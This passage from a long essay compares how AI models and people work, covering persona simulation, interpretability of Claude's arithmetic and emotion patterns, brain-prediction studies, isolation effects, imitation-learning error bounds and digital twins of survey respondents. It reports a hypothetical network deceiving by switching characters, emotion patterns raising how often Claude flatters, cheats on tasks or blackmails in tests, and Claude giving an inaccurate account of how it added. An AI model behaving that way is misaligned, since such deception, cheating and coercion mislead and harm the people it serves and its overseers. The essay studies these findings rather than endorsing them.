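These interventions are better evidence than a remark about a blazer, because they show that the network uses some of the same parts to produce the Assistant and people in stories. But they compare characters within one network and don't compare the network with a person. A novelist can give a murderer believable motives without going through the murderer's mental steps. Marks and colleagues also warn that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence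 look stronger than it is.

### What the characters leave unexplained

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their persona selection model explains. Assistants make some mistakes that hardly any person would make. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, then answered no, then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues think the network was simulating the Assistant badly, as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water might have a scientist character get it wrong. That may be right, but it makes the persona selection model difficult to refute, because human-like behaviour counts as evidence for it and much of the behaviour that isn't human-like can be explained as faulty simulation.

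Views also differ on what lies behind the Assistant. At one extreme, the network has goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the network is like an operating system, and only the characters it runs have goals. An intermediate view is that the network might contain a simple mechanism that switches between characters.

Marks and colleagues show how a network that switches between characters could deceive people without any character lying. Suppose developers train a network to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate a well-informed character who lies about the Olympics. Or it might switch, whenever the Olympics come up, to a character who knows nothing that happened after 2020 and so answers honestly. The denials would be identical, but a question about both the Olympics and an event from 2022 might reveal which character was answering,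 because the one whose knowledge stops in 2020 wouldn't know about the 2022 event either.

One experiment tested whether the Assistant's preferences affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. Claude had to continue the user's message, and it gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%.

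Across 50 versions of the message, in which a user's coin flip decides the task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a higher probability to whichever result led to the task it preferred. The same network before post-training usually gave the two results about equal probabilities. The coin doesn't depend on Claude's preferences, so post-training had made the network a worse predictor here. Marks and colleagues regard this as evidence against the view that an assistant is still purely a predictor of text. It could mean that the network itself has preferences, or that the Assistant's traits affect everything the network writes.

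### When training stops being imitation

Post-training can include more imitation, in which developers train the network to predict examples of good replies. It also usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the network writes a reply without a recorded human one to match, a person or program scores it, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

If people solve a certain mathematical problem 30% of the time, a network that imitates them perfectly gives the right answer with a probability of 0.3. Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers doesn't measure how closely the network resembles a person. The best possible network under that reward gives the right answer every time, and it may use a method that no person has ever used. The virtual rat also learned by reinforcement, but its reward measured how closely it followed a real rat, so the goal was still imitation.

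Reinforcement learning can produce abilities without human examples. Marks and colleagues point out that networks that started with random weights and saw no human games became better than people at chess and Go. A language model, however, begins reinforcement learning with what it learned in pretraining, and researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds. Marks and colleagues describe one experiment in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were uncommon in their pretraining data, which suggests that post-training mainly brings out existing abilities. In another experiment they describe, small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire new abilities.

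Developers greatly increased post-training in 2025. Marks and colleagues had the impression that their model still predicted assistants' behaviour just as well, but they report no measurements. They also think that much more post-training could make assistants less like the characters in pretraining text. The models in the following studies of addition and emotion had been through both pretraining and post-training, so we can't tell from their internals what imitation alone would produce.

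### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the network with features that are easier to interpret, then followed how those features affected one another and the answer.

Researchers found that a language model adds 36 and 59 along two main paths, which run at the same time. One path estimates the size of the sum by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60, which leads to a feature for "about 92". The other finds the last digit by combining a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5, much as a person might remember that 6 and 9 make 15. The answer is 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

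When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. But when they traced the answer in that conversation, they found the same features as before. The researchers explain that the model learned to describe addition by predicting explanations that people had written, but learned to add through whatever changes to its weights improved its predictions.

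Claude's answer and its explanation both match what a person might write. The explanation would be true of a person who carried the 1, but Claude did not add that way. In Marr's terms, Claude and such a person agree at the computational level and differ at the algorithmic level, though only partly, since many people also know the sums of single digits by heart. People's accounts of their own thinking can be wrong too, so a careful comparison would need evidence of how people add beyond their own descriptions.

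Claude also uses the path for the last digit outside arithmetic problems. In one academic reference, it had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The correct year, 1995, is 1959 plus 36. The researchers replaced the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 with one for adding two numbers that end in 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

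Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, describes another case in which a model takes steps unfamiliar to people. To find the month six months after August, a person might recite the months or picture them in a circle. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller version of the model behind Centaur, converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It represents the numbers with patterns of activity that form circles, like some of the small networks trained on modular addition.

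### Patterns for fear and joy

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal patterns that correspond more closely to how people behave. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion. They then recorded the network's activity as it processed the stories and calculated

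pattern for an emotion = average activity for its stories − average activity for all emotions

Finally, they removed the parts of each pattern that also varied strongly in emotionally neutral text.

These patterns respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When Sofroniew and colleagues raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000 but left the rest of the cheerful message unchanged, the pattern for "terrified" became more active in the network's later layers.

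The patterns also have a structure similar to the one psychologists find in people's ratings of emotions. They differ mainly in how pleasant the emotion is, but also to a large extent in how intense it is. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the correlations with human ratings were 0.81 for pleasantness and 0.66 for intensity. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since a simple analysis of which words occur in similar contexts might give a similar structure. The resemblance alone is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the patterns as people use emotions.

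To test whether the patterns affect behaviour, the researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Activities that activated the pattern for "blissful" tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the pattern for "hostile" tended to score lower (−0.74).

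Sofroniew and colleagues then added an emotion pattern to the network's activations while it processed half of the activities, but not the other half. Adding the "blissful" pattern raised an activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, Claude would choose an activity with a 212-point advantage about 77% of the time. Across 35 emotions, the patterns that had been most strongly linked with Claude's choices also changed those choices most. The researchers report that the patterns also affect how often Claude flatters users, cheats on tasks or blackmails someone in tests.

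They call this "functional emotions", meaning that internal representations of emotions push the model towards behaving like a person who has those emotions. The match is closer than for addition, because both the organisation of these representations and their effects resemble something in people. One plausible reason is that, during pretraining, representing emotions as people understand them helps a network predict what a character does next in a story, which often depends on whether the character is frightened or angry, whereas many methods of addition give the same sum.

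The match has limits. The patterns represent whichever emotion matters for the current or upcoming words, whether it belongs to Claude, the user or a character in a story, and don't seem to store a lasting mood. Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect a speaker's underlying emotion even when the speaker was hiding it or talking about something else. It did much better than chance on dialogues like those it had learned from, but when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the strongest responses contained little recognisable emotion.

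There is no good evidence that an emotional state persists in Claude's internal activity. The network's attention layers can instead use earlier words to recover an emotion when it becomes relevant. Human emotions may depend on quite different mechanisms, and nobody has compared interventions on the network with corresponding ones in human brains.

The results also don't show that Claude feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues say that functional emotions don't imply any subjective experience. They found the patterns using stories about characters, so the patterns show that the network represents what emotions are and uses this to choose its words, which it could do with or without feelings. Luo Lab, a research group at Stanford, considers it debatable whether people can learn about emotional computations in brains from those in a language model.

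### Predicting activity in the brain's language areas

Researchers have compared language models with brains by scanning people while they read or listen to sentences. They then give a language model the same sentences and test how well weighted sums of its activity predict the brain activity. In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues reported that the best models predicted nearly all of the variation that could be predicted given the noise in the recordings.

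A commenter on *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* lists more than a dozen papers of this kind as evidence that language models are not very alien, and mentions unpublished results in which larger models predicted brain activity better. The post's author replies that such papers concern the parts of the brain that process language, and that a match there wouldn't show that language models think like people in general.

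Even for language, some of the high scores have simpler explanations. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, 2024) reanalysed three sets of brain recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. Earlier studies had randomly chosen some moments in the recordings to fit the weights and others to test them. Brain activity at one moment resembles activity shortly before and after, so a predictor can score well just by identifying which moments are close together. A predictor that contained only this information beat the language models.

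Feghhi and colleagues then kept neighbouring moments together, so that the tests used separate stretches of the recordings. In the fMRI data, they explained most of the language models' success by the length of each sentence, its position in the passage and the meanings of its individual words. The models' representation of how words combine into sentences added only a little. Sentence length and position were also enough to explain why networks with random weights had scored surprisingly well in earlier work.

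Larger and more capable models don't necessarily match the brain better. In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues followed language models of eight sizes through training. The models' match with the brain's language areas developed mainly as they learned grammar and other rules of language. The match was less closely tied to their world knowledge and reasoning, which kept improving for longer.

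Once the models were better than people at predicting words, further improvement no longer reliably brought a closer match to the brain's language areas. Larger models have an advantage in these comparisons because they provide more internal measurements to fit to the brain data. When the comparison used the same number of measurements from every model, size did not reliably predict a closer match either. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the brain's language areas deal mainly with the form of language, so a language model can keep gaining knowledge and reasoning ability without becoming more like them.

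## What copies do when cut off from outside input

In nearly all the comparisons so far, the copy responded to outside input, such as a picture, a recorded movement or a sentence, and that input limited how far it could drift from the original. A free-running copy, which has only its own earlier outputs or internal activity to go on, has no such limit. But people change in isolation too, so a faithful copy should change as the person would.

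### What people experience in isolation

Researchers at McGill University began isolating volunteers in 1951. The volunteers lay on a soft bed in a sound-damped cubicle, wearing translucent goggles and cardboard gauntlets that covered their hands and forearms (Orne and Scheibe, 1964, *The Contribution of Nondeprivation Factors in the Production of Sensory Deprivation Effects*). They reported intense visual imagery, found it hard to concentrate and lost their sense of time and place. Time magazine's *Twilight of the Brain* adds that one student felt pellets from a tiny rocket ship hit his arm, and that two others each felt as if a second body were lying beside them.

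Orne and Scheibe suspected that some of these effects came from what the volunteers expected. Each of 20 students spent four hours alone in a well-lit room where they could hear cars and birds, so they were deprived only of company. For ten of them, the experimenter wore a white coat, asked about fainting spells, kept a tray of emergency drugs in view and pointed out an alarm button. The experimenter told the other ten that they were a control group and did none of this. The two groups then differed significantly on several of the tests that earlier researchers had used to show the effects of isolation.

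Later studies tried to reduce this problem. Daniel, Lovatt and Mason (2014), in *Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation*, put 36 people in a dark, silent chamber for 25 minutes, without an alarm button. Half of them had scored high on a questionnaire about proneness to hallucinations and half had scored low. They rated how strongly they had experienced various distortions of perception:

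| Average score for perceptual distortions | Everyday life | Alone in an office | Dark, silent chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to hallucinations | 3.3 | 5.8 | 10.8 |
| Not prone | 1.2 | 2.1 | 4.9 |

The groups differed by 2.2 points in everyday life and by 5.9 in the chamber. Isolation therefore made differences between people more visible, as heat did with the crabs. The volunteers knew they were in an unusual experiment, but a follow-up study, *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation*, found that their suggestibility did not predict what they reported. Anxiety did, and proneness to hallucinations was the best predictor.

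Losing a single sense can be enough to cause hallucinations. Merabet, Maguire and colleagues (2004), in *Visual Hallucinations During Prolonged Blindfolding in Sighted Subjects*, blindfolded 13 healthy adults for 96 hours. The volunteers could still walk about, talk and listen to music, and they recorded their experiences on tape without knowing what the recordings were for. Ten of them saw things that weren't there, generally from the first or second day. None of 18 people without blindfolds did. One volunteer saw only flashes of light, while the other nine saw more complex images, such as faces, cities or Elvis Presley. A few images fitted the situation. For example, one woman seemed to see the water pitcher she was pouring from. The volunteers knew the images were unreal, and in all but one case the images stopped when the blindfold came off.

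People who lose their sight can have such visions for years. The Swiss naturalist Charles Bonnet described the condition in 1760, according to *Beyond Hyperexcitability*. His 89-year-old grandfather had begun to see men, women, birds and buildings after cataract surgery, and knew they weren't real. *It Is All One-Sided* estimates that 10% of eye patients have Charles Bonnet syndrome, while *Understanding healthcare accessibility for military veterans living with Charles Bonnet Syndrome* gives an estimate of about 20% for people with moderate to severe visual impairment. Many patients don't mention their visions because they fear doctors will think they are mentally ill.

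*Compensatory hallucinogenesis across three neuropsychiatric disorders* offers one explanation, which is that the brain normally combines signals from the eyes with its own expectations and relies more on the expectations when the signals weaken. The parts of the brain that distinguish perception from imagination are mostly intact in these patients, which may be why they recognise that their hallucinations aren't real.

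### Human cortex without connections

A blindfolded person still hears, moves and talks. To treat severe epilepsy in children, surgeons sometimes isolate brain tissue much more completely. They disconnect all or a large part of one hemisphere from the rest of the brain, but leave it in place with its blood supply. The disconnected tissue then receives no signals from the senses (except, in some cases, smell) and can't move the body.

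Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, used scalp electrodes to record from ten such children while awake, before the operation and six months to three years after it. The isolated cortex produced large, slow waves, fewer than two a second. Its balance of slow and fast activity was typical of deep sleep, while the other side of the brain looked awake. But the waves were smaller and longer than those of a child in ordinary sleep, and the isolated cortex produced no spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain.

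The connected hemisphere had also lost its links to the other one, but its activity did not slow significantly. Colombo and colleagues conclude that the slow waves come mainly from losing the signals that rise from deeper parts of the brain. Some of those signals carry information from the senses, and others keep the cortex in its waking state. The isolated crab circuit also slowed down after losing chemical signals that controlled how it worked.

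The recordings suggest that the isolated cortex has little or no awareness, but Colombo and colleagues advise caution because people sometimes report experiences from states with similar waves. The tissue was also diseased, and its activity slightly slow, before the operation.

A person's response to losing input therefore depends on which input is lost. The visual system may produce images when sight is lost, while a cortex cut off from all its connections falls into something like sleep. An ordinary record of someone's actions contains little that resembles either response, so a network trained on such a record would have had little chance to learn them.

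### How a copy's errors accumulate

A free-running copy has a further problem that people don't have, because it learned from situations the person got into but must now deal with situations it produced itself. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much this can worsen the copy's performance.

Suppose that a task has T steps, and that a copy chooses a wrong action with an average probability of ε per step in the situations that the person met. If an error at one step had no effect on later steps, the copy would make εT errors on average. But one wrong action may take the copy into a situation that isn't in the record, where its next action is likely to be wrong too. In the worst case, an error at step t spoils that step and all the remaining ones, which makes T − t + 1 steps. If εₜ is the probability of an error at step t, then

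expected cost ≤ Σ εₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σ εₜ = εT²

The last step holds because the T probabilities average ε, so they add up to εT.

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the copy loses an average of 0.1 steps if errors don't accumulate and up to 10 if they do. It loses 10 only if it makes all its errors at the first step, which means going wrong there in 10% of runs and losing all 100 steps each time. If the errors are spread evenly, it loses at most about 5. Doubling the length of the task doubles the average loss if errors don't accumulate, but can quadruple it if they do.

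One remedy is to let the copy act, ask the person what they would have done in each situation it reaches, and train it on the answers. The total error then grows only in proportion to the number of steps, T, if the person could easily recover from any single mistake. But this requires the person to be available, and they can't say what they would do in a situation they don't understand.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the worse bound is often too pessimistic even without this help. For example, suppose a driver always takes the same action in the same situation, and a copy reproduces every action in n recorded drives. The chance that the copy disagrees with the driver anywhere on a new drive is roughly 1/n, multiplied by a factor that depends on how many rules the copy could have learned. The copy's drive is identical to the driver's until the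 first disagreement, and the copy can do badly on at most T steps after that, so its expected loss grows with T/n rather than T²/n.

Ross and Bagnell's bound still holds for any given error rate. The newer argument shows that, in this case, errors can't be frequent and also each do a lot of harm. If the copy often disagrees with the driver, its errors must be concentrated in a few drives, and each of those drives can only go wrong once.

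Foster and colleagues used a simulated walking robot and an Atari game to test whether copies do worse on longer runs. They scaled the rewards so that long and short runs counted equally, and found that the copies did not. The results for networks that generate text were similar but less clear.

For the better bound to hold, the copy must use the same rule at every step, the network must be able to represent the person's rule exactly, and the person must not vary at random. With a separate rule for each step, there is more to learn and the error can again grow with T². Foster and colleagues prove that when demonstrators vary at random, growth with T² is sometimes unavoidable, though not if mistakes are easy to recover from. People do vary, and nobody knows whether any network can represent a person's rule exactly.

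All these bounds also assume that the copy starts where the person started and acts in the same world. They don't cover a copy in a dark chamber if the person was recorded only on ordinary days.

### A network that hallucinates when blinded

Reichert, Seriès and Storkey (2013), in *Charles Bonnet Syndrome*, removed a network's input to see whether it would behave like a patient who had lost their sight. They used a deep Boltzmann machine, a network whose layers influence each other in both directions. Its units are either on or off, and each one switches on with probability

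1 / (1 + e^−(x + b))

where x is the input it gets from other units and b is its bias, which sets how easily it switches on. The network learned to generate pictures like those in its training data, which were either simple shapes or handwritten digits. Reichert and colleagues could also turn the activity of any layer back into a picture, to see what the network was representing.

When they replaced the input with a blank image, activity fell in every layer and the decoded pictures were blank too. They then added a mechanism that real nerve cells have. A cell that has been unusually quiet for hours or days becomes easier to excite, which brings its activity back to its normal level. In the network, each unit's bias changed repeatedly by

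η (p₀ − p)

where p₀ is the unit's normal average activity, p is its current average and η is a small constant. If a unit is normally on 20% of the time but only 5% when the network is blind, and η is 0.1, its bias rises by 0.015 at the first adjustment. The connections between units stayed as they were.

Nothing happened at first, but then the network abruptly began to produce pictures of digits or shapes while its input was still blank. Patients who lose their sight suddenly may also see nothing unusual for hours or days before their hallucinations begin, which is about as long as real cells take to adapt.

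The same mechanism can also be useful. When Reichert and colleagues blacked out 65% of the pixels in each picture instead of all of them, the network at first failed to recognise most pictures. After adapting, it recognised them nearly as well as intact ones. On this account, hallucinations are a side effect of a process that normally helps the brain cope with poor input.

Other tests reproduced more details of the syndrome:

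- When only the top half of the input was blank, the shapes appeared only in that half, as some patients report. They were also mostly small ones that fitted there.
- When the network saw one unchanging picture, it eventually began to represent other things instead, even though the picture was still there.
- When Reichert and colleagues temporarily silenced the lowest hidden layer, the hallucinations stopped. Magnetic stimulation of early visual areas had done the same in one patient.

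The third result is a match under intervention, but with only one patient. The other results resemble clinical reports, which vary a good deal and sometimes conflict.

This network learned from pictures, not from a record of anyone's behaviour, but it shows what a copy might lack. Training determined what the network hallucinated, but it hallucinated only after Reichert and colleagues added the adjustment by hand. A copy of a sighted person could have excellent internal representations of everything she has seen and still not hallucinate in the dark, because the process that changes her cells over several days leaves almost no trace in a record of normal sight.

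### Networks that replay routes

Some networks become active in a lifelike way without any such addition. As a rat runs along a path, cells in its hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory and navigation, fire in sequence, each at a particular place on the path. When the rat rests or sleeps, the cells often fire again in a similar order. Neuroscientists call this replay.

In 2024, Daniel Levenstein and colleagues trained networks to predict what a simulated animal would sense as it wandered. Every form of this training produced units that responded to particular places, like the cells in the hippocampus. But when the researchers removed the sensory input, only some of the networks produced activity that followed connected routes through the simulated space. These networks had recurrent connections, which let earlier activity influence later activity. They also received the direction of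 the animal's head and had learned to predict several observations in a row instead of only the next one.

The networks that met these conditions could replay places the animal had recently visited, and an artificial head-direction signal could steer the imagined route. The other networks had place cells that looked right while input was arriving, but they had no usable map without it, so comparing place cells alone would not have revealed the difference.

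Nanda Krishna and colleagues, also in 2024, explained mathematically how such activity can arise. Their networks tracked an animal's position from signals about its own movement, or its heading from how fast it was turning, rather than predicting sensations. Random noise disturbed the networks' units, so to stay accurate they had to learn to pull their activity back towards patterns that stand for real positions. Without input, the noise keeps the activity moving and the pull keeps it among those patterns, so the network revisits states it was in while the animal was moving.

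This correction also limits one kind of accumulating error. Without an outside signal, the network's activity may stop matching the animal's actual location, but it continues to represent some possible place. Ross and Bagnell's worst case, in which one error leads only to further errors, requires a copy that has not learned to recover. So a network can be stable in isolation if its training forced it to correct its own disturbances. In Levenstein's networks, training only to predict the next observation was not enough for that.

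### Language models left to themselves

When a language model writes, each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next. Usually a user interrupts with something new. In tests for the 2025 system card of Claude Opus 4, a report released with the model, Anthropic let two copies of the model talk to each other with almost no instructions.

In at least nine out of ten conversations, the two copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity and mutual gratitude, sometimes in Sanskrit, emoji or nearly empty messages. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to do this. The same pattern also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of another set of tests, in which the model had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one.

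The conversations mostly ended up in the same place, whereas random errors would have sent them in many directions, so a steady tendency is a better explanation. Even a slight tendency could be enough. If each message were 10% more effusive than the one before, the thirtieth would be about 16 times as effusive as the first. A human partner might change the subject, but here both speakers had the same tendency and, on the persona selection model, were two instances of the same character.

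No one knows whether people would do anything similar, because no experiment can have someone talk to an exact copy of herself. Two strangers with nothing to do would be a poor substitute, because they would have different interests and one would get bored sooner than the other.

In 2025, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider ran language-model agents in a continuous loop, with no task and a memory that lasted from one cycle to the next. In 18 runs with six models from four companies, he saw three kinds of behaviour. Some agents planned and carried out projects, some investigated their own thinking as a research subject, and others philosophised about their own nature. The behaviour depended heavily on the model, and some models did the same thing in every run.

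All six models learned from vast amounts of human writing, much of which must have been the same. If imitating people determined what a model does with free time, we would expect the models to be more alike. Their differences probably come largely from the companies' post-training. These studies are therefore better evidence about the assistants companies have made than about what a model trained only to imitate people would do when left alone.

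Szeider's results also offer little basis for a comparison with isolated people. The volunteers in the dark chamber rated their perceptions, whereas the agents produced text, and Szeider had no human group. An agent in a loop also hasn't lost a sense that it normally relies on, so its situation is more like that of a person with free time and a notebook.

### Learning during a long isolation

People adapt to isolation over time. *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain* (Marazziti, Russomanno and colleagues, 2026) reports that short, voluntary sessions in a flotation tank can be relaxing, while long confinement acts as a chronic stress. In a simulated Mars mission, 105 days of confinement did not significantly raise the volunteers' stress hormones, but 520 days did. People isolated for that long also keep thinking and learning, and a prisoner with a few textbooks may become a mathematician by the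 time he is released.

In 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that imitation can't give a network this ability if its weights stay fixed after training. He imagined a network that learns the video game Breakout by trial and error, improving over a million rounds as its weights change. A second network is trained on the whole process to predict the first one's moves, and then its weights are frozen. To continue as the first network would, the second has to reproduce the effects of all further changes to the first network's weights using only its own temporary internal activity. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out where a long learning process leads is to run that process, which means changing the weights.

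Byrnes applied this to language models with a thought experiment about linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. Suppose developers remove linear algebra and everything that depends on it from a model's training text, then put several textbooks on the subject into the trained model's input. He predicted that the model could not solve hard problems that the books don't cover or develop the subject further.

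His reason is that the ideas depend on one another. A reader who doesn't know what a matrix is can't follow a sentence about eigenvectors, which are defined using matrices. A language model computes each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the ones before it. The model would have to work out from scratch what matrices are and then what eigenvectors are, all within one pass, and do it again for the next token because its weights haven't changed. A student takes weeks or months to read the same book, but her brain changes as she reads, so a sentence that meant nothing to her in the first week is clear by the fourth.

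The most obvious reply is that a model can write notes to itself. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out up to 100,000 layers of computation in sequence, because each token passes a result from the last layer back to the first. The model could work out what a matrix is, write a good explanation and build on it later.

Byrnes answered that the notes are only more material to learn. If the student could send her finished notebook back to herself at the start of the course, she would still need weeks to understand it. One critic replied that a model might learn, through reinforcement, to write explanations that suit its own early layers, and to look for a better explanation when one doesn't help. The internal activity that the model stores for earlier text could then work much like changed weights. The critic conceded that current models are bad at this and might never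 learn it by imitating human text.

Other critics pointed to networks that learn in context, improving during use while their weights stay fixed. Researchers have trained some of them to imitate the complete learning histories of other networks, hoping the copies would pick up how to learn. Byrnes suspects that the copies pick up only what the other networks had learned by the end. If you watch a friend spend an hour finding a monster's weak point in a game, you may then beat the monster in five minutes, but you haven't become better at finding weak points.

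To tell the two apart, he proposed ending the record while the original was still improving and seeing whether the copy went on to exceed anything in the record. A critic who had cited one study as a success looked at its graph again and agreed that the study didn't show a copy doing this.

A third reply is to let the weights change. Some new systems can quickly turn a document into a small adjustment to a language model's weights, the same kind of adjustment that turned Llama into Centaur. Byrnes doubts that these systems learn in the full sense, but he accepts that a model that kept retraining itself on its own work would. But its ability to learn would then come from the retraining program, not from imitating people who learn.

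That seems right for copying a person. Such a copy would need the person's way of learning as well as what she knows now, and her record shows mainly the results of her learning. How much a network with fixed weights can do is a separate question. One critic observed that the limit on steps in a pass comes from the design of today's language models and would apply however they were trained.

Byrnes also suspected that language models are good at using concepts from their training data but poor at inventing new ones. AI's mathematical results later in 2026 make a strong version of that view hard to defend. Live Science reported that in September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. In November, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Anthropic and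 OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s.

A model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use. If they stayed fixed during those 88 hours, the agents made all their progress through what they wrote down and passed to one another. This supports the critics who said that notes can sustain long chains of new reasoning.

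It is weaker evidence about the linear algebra case, because the agents already had the concepts needed to state the problem and may not have had to master a whole new subject from their own notes. How much of the method was their own is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen that work.

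These results don't show what imitation can do by itself either, because the developers had also trained such models by reinforcement. A program that checks proofs also gives a model reliable information about its mistakes that an isolated copy would lack. Byrnes pointed out that people did mathematics for centuries without such programs.

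## Copies of particular people

Nobody has built a copy of a particular person that could go on studying for years as that person would. Most existing copies of individuals answer survey questions. To make one, researchers usually put a file about somebody into the input of a general language model and ask it to answer as that person. This doesn't train the model, so its weights stay the same whoever it imitates, and only the input changes. Any similarity between how the model and that person work internally, beyond what language models share with people in general, would be a coincidence.

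Researchers and companies often call these copies digital twins. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) builds them from existing surveys on topics such as employment, family and use of time. According to the paper, every twin leaves something out, and the aim is only for its answers to be close enough to the person's to be useful.

### Interviews with a thousand people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, made copies of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours on their life story and their views on current issues. Each copy was a language model with that person's whole interview transcript in its input. The participants also answered the General Social Survey (a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour), took a personality test, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks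 later they repeated everything except the interview.

They repeated the tests because people don't always give the same answer twice. To allow for this, Park and colleagues divided each copy's accuracy by the person's own consistency:

normalised accuracy = (share of the person's answers that the copy gives) / (share that the person repeats)

Suppose a woman answers 100 questions and gives the same answer to 81 of them two weeks later. A copy that matches 69 of her original answers has a normalised accuracy of 69/81, or 0.85. These numbers are close to the real averages, which were 68.85% for the copies and 81.25% for the people.

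The copies got nearly a third of the answers wrong, despite their normalised accuracy of 85%. Normalised accuracy can also exceed 1. Imagine someone who gives his usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times in ten and the opposite answer otherwise. He will repeat himself 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, but a copy that always gives his usual answer will match him 90% of the time and score 1.10.

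The figure also needs a baseline, because many questions get the same answer from most people. Park and colleagues provide one in the 2026 revision of their study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They used a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and left out survey questions that overlapped with the interview.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Normalised |
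|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.44 |
| The commonest answer, for everybody | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Copy given demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Copy given a paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% | 0.75 |
| Copy given other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Copy given the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Copy given both | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 |

Giving everybody the most common answer uses no information about the individual and has a normalised accuracy of 0.75. Demographic facts add almost nothing. The interview closes about half of the gap between this baseline and the person's own consistency, and the interview and survey together close two-thirds of it, so these copies do capture something individual.

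The copies look up some answers in the interviews, which contain the answer to about one in ten of the scored questions and a basis for inferring it for roughly another four in ten. For example, if someone mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that she probably has no supervisor at work. In the 2024 version, deleting 80% of each transcript lowered the normalised accuracy only from 0.85 to 0.79, and replacing the transcript with a list of facts lowered it to 0.83. The copies seem to combine a few facts about a person with general knowledge of what such people tend to say. This can produce accurate answers even if the process is nothing like the way the person makes up her mind.

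The interviews didn't help predict what people do with money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 2026 copies' predictions of people's choices in the games were off by an average of 0.27 when the copies were given only demographic facts, and by 0.29 when they were given the interview and survey answers. When the participants played again, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

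In the five experiments, the 2024 copies reproduced the four effects that appeared in people and, like the people, did not show the fifth. But the copies exaggerated the effects. In an experiment on how power influences trust, the effect was 0.33 standard deviations in people and 2.97 in the copies. Across the five experiments, the effects in people and copies had a correlation of 0.98, but one effect was far larger than the others (9.45 in people and 12.59 in the copies), and a single outlier that extreme can produce a high correlation almost by itself.

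### Digital twins and unfamiliar questions

The interviews and the General Social Survey cover similar topics, such as family, work, religion and politics. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested copies on less familiar questions. It collected answers to 500 questions from each of 2,058 Americans, who spent nearly two and a half hours on them in total. The questions covered personality, reasoning, attitudes to money and classic experiments on biased judgement. The participants also repeated some of the tasks, and matched their own earlier answers with 82% accuracy. Copies made from the rest of the data reached 72%, a normalised accuracy of 0.88.

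Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people to 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share a certain news article or apply for a certain job. Each twin, usually the language model GPT-4.1, received all of the person's earlier answers and then the new questions. The measure of accuracy was

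accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale

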